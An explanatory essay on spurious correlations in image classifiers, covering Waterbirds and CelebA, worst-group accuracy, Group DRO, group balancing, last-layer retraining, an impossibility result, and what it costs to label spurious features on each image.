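# Synthetic spurious features as a substitute for costly labels in robustness training

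## Spurious features, groups and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes, such as cow and camel. Engineers train it on pictures that people have already labeled, adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels. This training doesn't determine which features of a picture the classifier uses. People mostly photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well by telling grass from sand, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Researchers call the link between cow and grass a spurious correlation.

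Many of the methods that correct this failure need a record of whether the misleading property is present in each training image. Those records are expensive, so some researchers plant artificial misleading features in the data, which they can record as they add them, and train a model to resist those features. It is much less clear how far that resistance carries over to correlations that nobody planted. Describing these attempts requires a few terms, nearly all of which can be illustrated with a dataset of bird pictures.

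### Core and spurious features

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset around this kind of failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. Every other species counts as a landbird. They cut each bird out of its photograph in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), using the masks that come with the collection, and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the remaining 5% of each class the opposite background.

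A core feature is a property of the image that determines the label, here the bird's appearance. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Here that is the background, since a mallard pasted onto a bamboo forest is still a waterbird. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) describe a spurious feature as predictive of the label but not causally related to it.

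Which feature is spurious depends on the classifier's task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with the same birds. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. The pixels alone therefore can't determine which feature is spurious; somebody has to decide what the labels mean. The survey also argues that the strength of a correlation has no bearing on whether it is spurious, since even a perfect correlation can be. A perfect one would be the worst case for training a classifier. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, the bird and the background would predict the labels equally well, and the data would give no reason to prefer either. Waterbirds is less extreme because it contains some exceptions.

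Even the core feature has a small flaw in this dataset. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script identifies waterbirds by matching parts of species names, and it mislabels two landbirds, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, as waterbirds. This is presumably because "Western" contains "tern". The error probably matters little, because it occurs in both the training and test images and a network can learn it.

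### Groups

A group consists of all images that share one class and one value of the spurious feature. With two classes and two backgrounds, Waterbirds has four groups. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, number them with a formula that is handy for keeping the terms apart. Write $y$ for the class (0 for landbird, 1 for waterbird) and $s$ for the spurious feature (0 for land, 1 for water). The group is then

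$$g = 2y + s.$$

Groups 0 and 3, where $y = s$ as usual, are the majority groups, and groups 1 and 2, where $y \neq s$, are the minority groups. An image's value of $s$ is its spurious-feature label, which many papers call an attribute annotation, and its value of $g$ is its group label. Since a classifier's training set already includes $y$, only the spurious-feature label must be added to determine the group label.

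Izmailov and colleagues list the size of each group in Waterbirds:

| Group | $g$ | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 3,498 | 73% | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 1 | 184 | 4% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 2 | 56 | 1% | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 3 | 1,057 | 22% | 133 |

The training set has 4,795 images, of which 240 break the pairing of bird and background. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, and only 5% of the waterbirds appear on land, so a classifier has just 56 such images to learn from.

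### How an average hides a failure

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. For training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's answer on one image is from the correct label. The spurious feature $s$ appears nowhere in the formula. Every image has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land together make up about 1.2% of what training tries to reduce. A classifier that ignored the bird and read only the background would already get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%.

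ERM could avoid that classifier, because the bird is also in the picture and predicts the label better. But *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that ERM tends towards whichever feature is easier to learn, and that large networks can memorize the exceptions instead of learning the core feature from them. Results from Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups.

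Those two figures can coexist because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of the majority images right and 40% of the minority images. With 95% of the images in the majority, its average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.9605,$$

or about 96%. A classifier that is right 96% of the time on every group has practically the same average. Yet the first one does worse than a coin toss whenever the background is unusual, and nobody could tell the two apart from the average alone.

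The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For a classifier $f$, with $n_g$ test images in group $g$,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The classifier that reads only the background scores 95% on average and 0% by this measure. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) goes one step further and trains for the worst group directly, which takes group labels on the training images. Even a method that trains without them needs group labels on the test images, because the formula cannot be computed otherwise.

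*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of an ERM classifier on each of the four groups. The classifier reached 99.3% on landbirds on land and 96.3% on waterbirds on water, but 73.3% on landbirds on water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land. The reported average is 97.3% because of how researchers compute averages on this dataset. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, but weighted the groups by their shares of the skewed training set when they reported average accuracy. The reported average therefore reflects performance when the correlation between bird type and background still holds. With equal weight on each group, the average is 85.4%.

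The validation set was split evenly so that accuracy on the rare groups could be measured more precisely. With the training set's proportions, it would have held about 14 waterbirds on land, and each image would have accounted for 7 percentage points of that group's accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues could avoid this only because they were making the images themselves. In a dataset of collected photographs, the rare groups are also rare in the validation set, which makes estimates of worst-group accuracy noisier.

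Worst-group accuracy is also far more sensitive to the details of training than average accuracy is. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after a single pass through the training data, the average fell from 97.3% to 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%. That is close to what a classifier that used only the background would get. Worst-group accuracy for plain ERM on Waterbirds also varies between papers. Izmailov and colleagues got 68.9% without tuning their ERM models for the worst group, while Liu and colleagues got the 72.6% above with such tuning. A gain of ten points over another team's baseline may come from tuning alone, so it is safer to compare a method with the ERM model that the same researchers trained.

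### CelebA, and where spurious features come from

Nearly every paper in this area also uses CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other colours, and the spurious feature is the person's sex, because 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The ERM classifier of Liu and colleagues had an average accuracy of 95.6%, but its accuracy on blond men was 47.2%.

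CelebA also shows that a group counts as a "minority" because of its pairing of label and spurious feature, whatever its size. Liu and colleagues count women who are not blond as a minority group because they break the link between women and blond hair. Yet they are the largest of the four groups, with 71,629 images, and the ERM classifier reached 95.1% accuracy on them. The classifier does poorly mainly on the group that is both mismatched and rare.

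Waterbirds and CelebA differ in a more basic way that is important to any claim that training on artificial features helps with real ones. Spurious features enter a dataset in three ways.

An experimenter can insert a spurious feature into the data. Colored MNIST, which Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, applies colour filters to images of handwritten digits to test whether a model learns the digit or the colour. *Peel, Don't Whack* stamps the text "© PHOTOSTOCK" onto Waterbirds-style images so that the watermark correlates with the class. Harutyunyan and colleagues leave the image unchanged and add a fixed vector to its embedding, the list of numbers by which a pretrained network represents it. In all these cases the experimenter designs the feature, and it is usually the same each time.

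An experimenter can also composite images from real photographs. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by placing birds from some photographs onto lakes and forests from others, and they chose the 95% figure. UrbanCars, another dataset in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, does the same with photographs of cars and scenes from Places.

Finally, a spurious correlation can arise naturally when the data are collected, without anyone inserting it, as in CelebA. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two sources of such correlations. Some hold in the world, as waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures in a collection happen to carry a photographer's signature.

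Much of the literature calls both of the first two routes "synthetic". Jiang and colleagues mark Waterbirds as synthetic and CelebA as natural, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also calls Waterbirds a synthetic benchmark. The word is a fair description of how the dataset was made, but it obscures a difference between inserted features and composited backgrounds. A watermark is one string of text, while the water backgrounds are many different photographs of oceans and lakes, which a network has to recognize as the same kind of thing. A composited background is still simpler than a natural one, because the pasted lake has no connection with the light or the posture of the bird in front of it. A model that learned from inserted features and then does well on Waterbirds has passed a test harder than its training task, but it has not yet been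 tested on a natural correlation.

The route also determines how we learn the value of $s$. A script that inserts a watermark or pastes a background can record the value, so labelling $s$ in Waterbirds took no work beyond making the dataset. With natural features, somebody has to inspect the images. Izmailov and colleagues use a large set of chest X-rays to train networks to detect a collapsed lung. Most of the X-rays that show the condition also show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it, and networks trained on this set do much worse on patients without one. These include patients who have not yet been treated, for whom detection matters most. The researchers know of no image that shows a drain in a patient without the condition, so the dataset lacks one of the usual four groups. The training images have no drain labels, and in the validation and test sets only the images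 of patients with the condition have them.

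## Why robustness methods ask for labels on the spurious feature

Izmailov and colleagues had to leave Group DRO and group reweighting out of their comparison of training methods on these chest X-rays, because both methods need the group of every training image and the training images have no drain labels. A third method, which retrains only the last layer of a network, needs group labels for just a small separate set. The three methods use the label at different points.

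### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues start from a training set of triples $(x, y, g)$: an image, its class and its group. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on the training images of group $g$. ERM minimizes the average over all images, whereas Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta).$$

To train on one image at a time, they give each group a weight $q_g$, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and solve

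$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta).$$

For any fixed $\theta$, the inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so this is the same problem. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw a training image $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Raise the weight of that group: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(x, y; \theta))$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
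3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(x, y; \theta)$.

The group label determines which images step 1 can draw and which weight steps 2 and 4 use. It does not appear in the loss and is not an input to the classifier, so new images need no group label after training.

Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the loss is 2.0 on waterbirds on land but 0.1 on landbirds on land. If those losses stayed the same, ten draws from each group would raise the first group's weight relative to the second's by a factor of $e^{1.9}$, or almost seven. The network would then take much larger steps on the waterbirds it gets wrong. The reweighting adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training, so the labels are the main expense.

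Group labels were not enough by themselves, though. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero on every group, so minimizing the highest group loss has little effect. On CelebA, Group DRO with standard settings had the same worst-group accuracy as ERM, 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, for example with a much stronger penalty on large parameters. With that penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ERM.

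They also used the labels to compensate for small groups being easier to overfit. They added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its number of training images and $C$ is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land, and adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Balancing the groups

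A simpler method fixes the weights in advance. Each image gets a weight $w_g = n/n_g$, the inverse of its group's share of the training set, and training minimizes the weighted average loss. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4. This method uses the spurious-feature labels to compute the weights before training, which is otherwise ERM.

Sagawa and colleagues implemented this by drawing from each group with equal probability. In 4,795 draws, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would then come up about 21 times. They compared the result with ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" tend to go with contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

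| Dataset | ERM | Balanced groups | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Balancing provides most of the gain on the two image datasets but slightly reduces performance on MultiNLI, where the researchers suspect it overemphasized the rare group. Some groups are harder to fit than others, so a group's size is only a rough guide to how much weight it needs. Group DRO adjusts the weights as the groups' losses change.

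Discarding images can also improve worst-group accuracy. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained ERM on subsets of just 512 Waterbirds images, using embeddings from a pretrained network. They balanced the classes and raised the minority share within each class from about 5% to 10%. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 84.2% for ERM on the full training set, which is more than nine times larger. But they needed to know the background of every image to choose those subsets.

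### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use far fewer group labels. Their method, deep feature reweighting, splits a network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into an embedding, and a final linear layer, which turns the embedding into a class. They first train the whole network with ERM, without group labels. Then they discard the final layer and run the extractor on a separate set of images with equal numbers from each group. Finally, they fit a new linear layer to those embeddings by logistic regression. For stability, they repeat the fit ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

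Group labels are used only to build the balanced set. Izmailov and colleagues draw that set from the validation images. In Waterbirds, the smallest validation groups have 133 images each, so a balanced set of all four groups can have at most 532.

This works because ERM learns more about the birds than its worst-group accuracy suggests. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested each network on ordinary test images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

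| Training images that follow the correlation | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.6% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background could classify birds in images with the backgrounds removed. So it had learned the core feature, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

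The same seems to be true of the gains from Group DRO. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of about 69% for ERM and 90.6% for Group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on the same balanced data, ERM reached 91.1% and Group DRO 90%. On every dataset where they ran this comparison, the advantage of the group methods over ERM shrank to at most 2 points. The labels had mostly improved the weighting of features that ERM had already learned. This raises the question of why a training procedure can't find that weighting without the labels.

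### Two features that fit equally well

In the simplest case, every training image has two binary features, $a$ and $b$, that both equal the label $y$. The training set then contains only two kinds of example, $(a, b, y) = (0, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$.

Suppose that $a$ is the bird and $b$ is the background, so a good classifier should use $a$. If we swap the names, so that $a$ is the background and $b$ is the bird, the list of examples does not change. A training procedure that receives only inputs and labels therefore returns the same classifier in both situations. On a test image with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the right answer is 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, so the classifier is right in one and wrong in the other. For any such procedure, the classifier's accuracies on mismatched images in the two situations add up to 100%.

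Exceptions in the training data do not necessarily help. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ each agree with the label on 90% of images, independently of each other given the label. Then both are right on 81% of images, only $a$ on 9%, only $b$ on another 9%, and neither on 1%. The features now disagree on 18% of images, but swapping their names again changes nothing, so nobody can tell from the data which half of those are the minority images that deserve more weight.

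A real network will usually favour either the bird or the lake because of its architecture, its earlier training or the number of pixels each occupies. None of these depends on what the labels are supposed to mean. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022) make the same point in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, where they call bias "a human-defined concept" that can vary from task to task.

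### The impossibility result

The problem extends beyond these symmetric examples. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, the data contain no statistical trace that identifies the core feature.

They assume that the data come from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. Their "invariant" features $X_v$ correspond to core features and are defined as the direct causes of the label, so that $Y = g_v(X_v, \epsilon_v)$, with noise $\epsilon_v$ independent of $X_v$. All other features, $X_s$, are spurious. The learner sees an input $X = q(X_v, X_s)$, which may scramble the features but loses no information about them ($q$ is injective). The examples come from several environments, such as hospitals or years, and the spurious correlation may vary between environments. The learner gets the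 examples pooled, with no record of which environment each came from. The theorem also requires $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$.

Their theorem says that for any such distribution $P(X, Y)$ there is a second causal model that generates exactly the same distribution but has different invariant features, and at least one of these is spurious in the original model. With one feature of each kind, the proof comes down to factoring the same joint distribution in another order:

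$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

The right-hand side, read from left to right, gives the second model, in which the old spurious feature causes the label and the two together cause the old invariant feature. This is also a legitimate causal model, because any conditional distribution can be written as a function of its inputs and random noise.

Lin and colleagues give a numerical example without the symmetry. Feature $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ agrees 85% of the time. In one model, $X_1$ causes the label, and $X_2$ agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second model, $X_2$ causes the label, and $X_1$ agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. If we pool two equally large environments, both models give the same table:

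| | $X_2 = Y$ | $X_2 \neq Y$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1 = Y$ | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| $X_1 \neq Y$ | 21.25% | 3.75% |

The core feature is the better predictor in one model and the spurious feature is the better predictor in the other, so a rule such as "trust the stronger feature" picks the wrong feature in one of them. When the data is separated by environment, the core feature is easy to identify, because only the true cause agrees with the label equally often in both environments.

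They then turned the example into two image datasets of coloured handwritten digits. In CMNIST the label follows the digit's shape and colour is spurious, and in MCOLOR it is the other way round. On the test images, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. They compared ERM with two methods that try to do without extra labels: EIIL, which guesses the environments, and LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong. They also ran invariant risk minimization (IRM), which receives the true environments and looks for a predictor that is optimal in all of them. Test accuracy was:

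| Method | Receives environments | CMNIST | MCOLOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method without environment labels drops below 22% on one of the two datasets. EIIL looks successful when tested only on CMNIST, but a method that needs no labels may work well on a benchmark because its built-in biases happen to match that benchmark.

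The theorem does not require the missing information to be a spurious-feature label, since environment labels are enough in the example and need not record colour or shape. Lin and colleagues also propose a method that infers the environments from other information, such as when or where a photograph was taken. For this to work, that information must not help predict the label once the core features are known, and it must split the data so that every spurious correlation varies between the parts.

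Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method on CelebA, with smiling as the class and the person's sex as the spurious feature. They used seven other attributes, such as age and eyeglasses, as side information. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% for ERM and 67.3% for their method. With sex labels, IRM reached 75.0%, but Group DRO reached only 58.1%. Side information can therefore replace much of what sex labels provide, but someone also had to record the seven attributes. Harutyunyan and colleagues consider spurious-feature labels "generally necessary" when all the data come from a single environment and there is no side information.

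### When the core feature predicts better

Waterbirds is easier than the general case the theorem covers, because the bird determines the label exactly, while the background is wrong on 240 training images. If we assume that the core feature is never wrong, those 240 images rule out the background. The theorem calls for an extra assumption of this kind, and it seems reasonable here. With unlimited data, ERM would also rule out the background, because a classifier that used only the background could never reach zero loss.

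With 4,795 images, however, a network can fit the training set as well by using the background and memorizing the 240 exceptions as it can by using the bird, and it tends to use the easier feature. When Sagawa and colleagues made memorizing harder with the strong penalty on parameters, the network trained with ERM still relied on the background and no longer fit many of the exceptions. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing.

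Researchers disagree about how strongly networks prefer the easy feature. Kirichenko and colleagues describe earlier work by Shah and colleagues in which networks relied completely on a simple feature and ignored a complex one that was just as predictive. They repeated the experiment with two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder, such as a car or a truck, that always matched the label. When the top half always matched it too, the network scored 0% on the worst group. When the top half was wrong on 1% or 5% of the training images, the network learned the bottom half well, which was clearest when the researchers blacked out the top half at test time. A network can therefore learn much of the core feature from data with only a few exceptions, even if it doesn't rely on that feature enough.

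Harutyunyan and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they made the spurious feature easier to read without changing the correlation. They used embeddings from DINOv2, a network that other researchers had pretrained on a large set of unlabelled images. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to predict a feature from the embeddings, recovered the bird's class with about 95% accuracy but the background with only about 65%. (For an ordinary ResNet-50, the figures were 85% and 81%.) They then added a fixed vector to the embeddings of all images with one background and subtracted it from the rest, which raised the probe's accuracy on the background to 100%. They call this version of the dataset Waterbirds-severe.

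On subsets of 512 images, the change lowered the worst-group accuracy of ERM from 88.5% to 75.7%. Group DRO fell from 91.1% to 86.9%, so its lead over ERM grew from under 3 points to 11. The embeddings still encoded the bird, which predicted the label as well as before. Group labels help more when the spurious feature is easier to read from the embeddings, and less when the pretrained network has already made it less prominent.

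### Which feature, and its value on each image

A column of spurious-feature labels records both which feature to ignore, such as the background, and the value of that feature on each image. Choosing the feature is a single decision for the whole dataset, while labeling its values takes work on every image. Sagawa and colleagues rely on both kinds of information, using prior knowledge of the spurious correlation to define the groups and assuming that they know the group of each training image.

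Researchers may know which feature is spurious without having labels for it, or the reverse. With the chest X-rays, they know that the drain is spurious but not which training images show one. CelebA is closer to the reverse, since it comes with dozens of recorded attributes for each face. Bao and colleagues tested their method against 38 of them as possible hidden biases. Somebody still has to decide which attributes a classifier should ignore, and the answer changes with the task. Hair colour is the class in the usual CelebA task, but Lin and colleagues used it as side information when they predicted smiling.

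The impossibility result applies to deciding which feature is spurious. Computation on images and class labels can't settle that without a further assumption, such as that the core feature never errs. Labeling the feature's value in each image is a more practical problem. If we know that the background is the spurious feature, a program that recognizes backgrounds could label the images, and some methods try to guess the groups from a network's mistakes. Bao and colleagues point out that finding hidden biases in the first place also takes time and often expert knowledge.

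A researcher who creates a synthetic spurious feature by adding a vector to some image embeddings knows, without collecting labels, that the vector is spurious and which images have it. If the dataset also has a natural spurious feature, adding the vector doesn't reveal what that feature is or which images have it.

### What the labels buy

When Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds in 2019, group labels seemed to help a great deal. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50 from 63.7% to 91.4% in the table above, a gain of almost 28 points. Later comparisons have shown smaller gains. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results from an earlier benchmark, also with a ResNet-50, in which ERM reached 69.1%, balanced sampling 77.7% and Group DRO 78.6%. The method that Park and colleagues propose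 still uses group labels. It computes the average embedding of each group during training and penalizes a classifier for relying on the differences between backgrounds, and it reached 91.2%.

Much of the older gap came from features in which the background was nearly as easy to detect as the bird. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoided this problem by training only a classifier on frozen DINOv2 embeddings. On the full Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy was 84.23% with ERM and 92.43% with Group DRO, which cuts the worst-group error roughly in half. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

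The comparison slightly favours Group DRO, though, because the researchers chose each method's settings by test-set accuracy and tried up to 24 combinations for Group DRO but only 4 for ERM. When they instead chose settings using held-out validation images, which is fairer, they saw no significant change.

A more serious qualification is that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, achieved most of the gain without any spurious-feature labels, reaching 90.03%. The researchers attribute this to DINOv2, whose embeddings represent objects better than backgrounds, so the most similar image tends to show a similar bird. The result depends on the dataset. With 512 training images from CelebA, the nearest-neighbour classifier had a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8%, compared with 49.9% for ERM and 61.5% for Group DRO. On a two-class version of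 MultiNLI, all three methods scored within about a point of each other, at around 87%, so the group labels gave no benefit.

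## What the labels cost and how few are enough

Whether gains like these justify the labels depends on what the labels cost, but papers that call them expensive seldom give a figure. Liu and colleagues write that group labels for a whole training set can be "extremely expensive". Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, call them "presumably more expensive" than class labels, because the annotator has to understand both the class and the spurious feature. Neither paper gives a figure. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, add that annotators can be biased and that privacy can make sensitive attributes unavailable, problems that money may not solve.

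Someone has to identify a spurious feature, record its value on each image, and repeat both steps for every additional feature. Published figures exist for at least the first step, and they are surprisingly low.

### Finding the feature

In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for spurious features in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each. They started from a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, because single neurons in such networks often respond to something a person can recognize, such as wires or water. For each class, they picked the five neurons that contributed most to the network's prediction. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the five images that most activated each neuron, with heat maps over the relevant region. They decided whether the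 region showed part of the object, a separate object or the background.

The study covered only 232 classes, because the researchers thought all 1,000 could be too expensive. Five workers judged each of the 1,160 neurons from these classes, and the majority called 160 neurons, from 93 classes, spurious. Workers earned $0.10 per task and about $8 an hour, which implies 45 seconds a task. Five judgments per neuron would therefore take about 73 hours and cost $580, or $3.60 per spurious feature found, before bonuses and fees. The total is uncertain, because the paper also reports 205 workers with 5.66 tasks each, which makes only about 1,160 judgments. Even at the higher figure, labeling all 1,000 classes would have cost about $2,500.

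Labeling took even less time in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022). One machine-learning researcher reviewed ten candidate features per class, each a direction in which the embeddings of that class vary. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person then removed doubtful cases, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One is the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images. Pictures of a feeder without any bird led four ImageNet networks to predict "hummingbird".

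Both searches can find only features that the starting network already responds to. Singla and Feizi also warn that theirs may miss features with no specific location in the image, such as a person's sex in CelebA. The people who judge the features also need a workable definition of "spurious". In an early version of the study, workers had to mark a feature as spurious if removing it would leave the object's label unchanged, so they marked a dog's limbs as spurious. Singla and Feizi then asked workers whether the feature was part of the object instead.

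Sometimes finding the feature is enough to act on it. Neuhaus and colleagues write a network's score $f_k(x)$ for class $k$ as a constant plus a contribution $\alpha_l(x)$ from each direction $l$. They then subtract the positive contributions of the set $S_k$ of directions that the researcher marked as spurious:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}.$$

They report that this makes networks depend less on the spurious features and has a negligible effect on test accuracy. It requires no image labels or retraining, but it helps only if the marked direction captures the feature and little else.

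### Labelling it on every image

Group DRO and group balancing need the value of the feature on each training image. Neuhaus and colleagues call relabelling the training images of the affected ImageNet classes "not feasible". With about 1,300 images per class, 322 features would require roughly 420,000 yes-or-no judgments. At the pay and pace of Singla and Feizi's workers, these would cost about $42,000 and take more than 5,000 hours, compared with 13 hours for finding the features.

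This estimate is crude. A yes-or-no question about a single image probably takes less than 45 seconds, but having a second person label each image would double the cost. The same rates put the CelebA training set at about $16,000 and the Waterbirds training set at $480. Cost is therefore a weak reason to avoid labeling a dataset the size of Waterbirds, but a more plausible one for chest X-rays, where someone with medical training has to look for the drain.

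Most of the labels also go to images that add little. If the rarest group makes up a share $p$ of the images, a researcher has to label $m/p$ randomly chosen images to expect $m$ from that group. For 50 waterbirds on land, that is

$$\frac{50}{56/4795} \approx 4{,}281,$$

or 89% of the training set. Class labels cut the work, because nobody needs to look at landbirds to find waterbirds on land. The source of the images matters even more:

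| Images to choose from | Waterbirds on land | Labels needed to expect 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole training set | 56 of 4,795 | 4,281 |
| Waterbirds in the training set | 56 of 1,113 | 994 |
| Whole validation set | 133 of 1,199 | 451 |
| Waterbirds in the validation set | 133 of 266 | 100 |

Collected photographs don't come with such an evenly split validation set. Finding 50 blond men in CelebA would mean searching about 5,900 random training images, or somewhat fewer than 900 if the search were limited to images of blond people.

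### Every further feature

Each spurious feature must be labelled separately, so the labelling work grows in proportion to the number of features, but the number of groups grows exponentially. With two classes and $k$ features that are each present or absent, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. Ten features give 2,048 groups, so the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds would provide just over two per group even if spread evenly. Tsirigotis and colleagues call this a "curse of generative dimensionality" and conclude that no realistic dataset can contain every combination.

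CivilComments is a collection of online comments, labelled for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic identities. One comment can mention several identities, and Group DRO is not designed for overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it with a cruder feature: whether the comment mentions any identity. They measured accuracy on all 16 combinations of identity and toxicity. Worst-group accuracy was 57.4% for ERM and 69.9% for Group DRO. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as Group DRO and requires no group labels.

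### Labels only for tuning

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, uses no group labels on the training images. It first trains a network with ERM for a limited number of passes and collects the error set $E$, which holds the training images that this network gets wrong. A second network then trains on all the images, with those in $E$ repeated $\lambda$ times:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if image } i \text{ is in } E, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

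JTT assumes that a network stopped early relies on the background and has not yet memorized the exceptions, so its errors indicate which examples belong to minority groups. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Averaged over these two datasets plus MultiNLI and CivilComments, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO.

On Waterbirds, its errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the error set, or 49 of about 257 images. The rates for the other groups imply that about 136 images, more than half of the set, showed waterbirds on water, the usual pairing. Liu and colleagues suspect that the set includes these images because waterbirds are the rarer class. Worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when they removed the waterbirds on water from the set, so part of JTT's gain on this dataset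 comes from giving more weight to the rarer class.

If only some examples can be labelled, the error set would also be a good choice. By the same arithmetic, it contains about 185 waterbirds, and labelling only those would find 49 on land. Finding as many by sampling waterbirds at random would take almost 1,000 labels.

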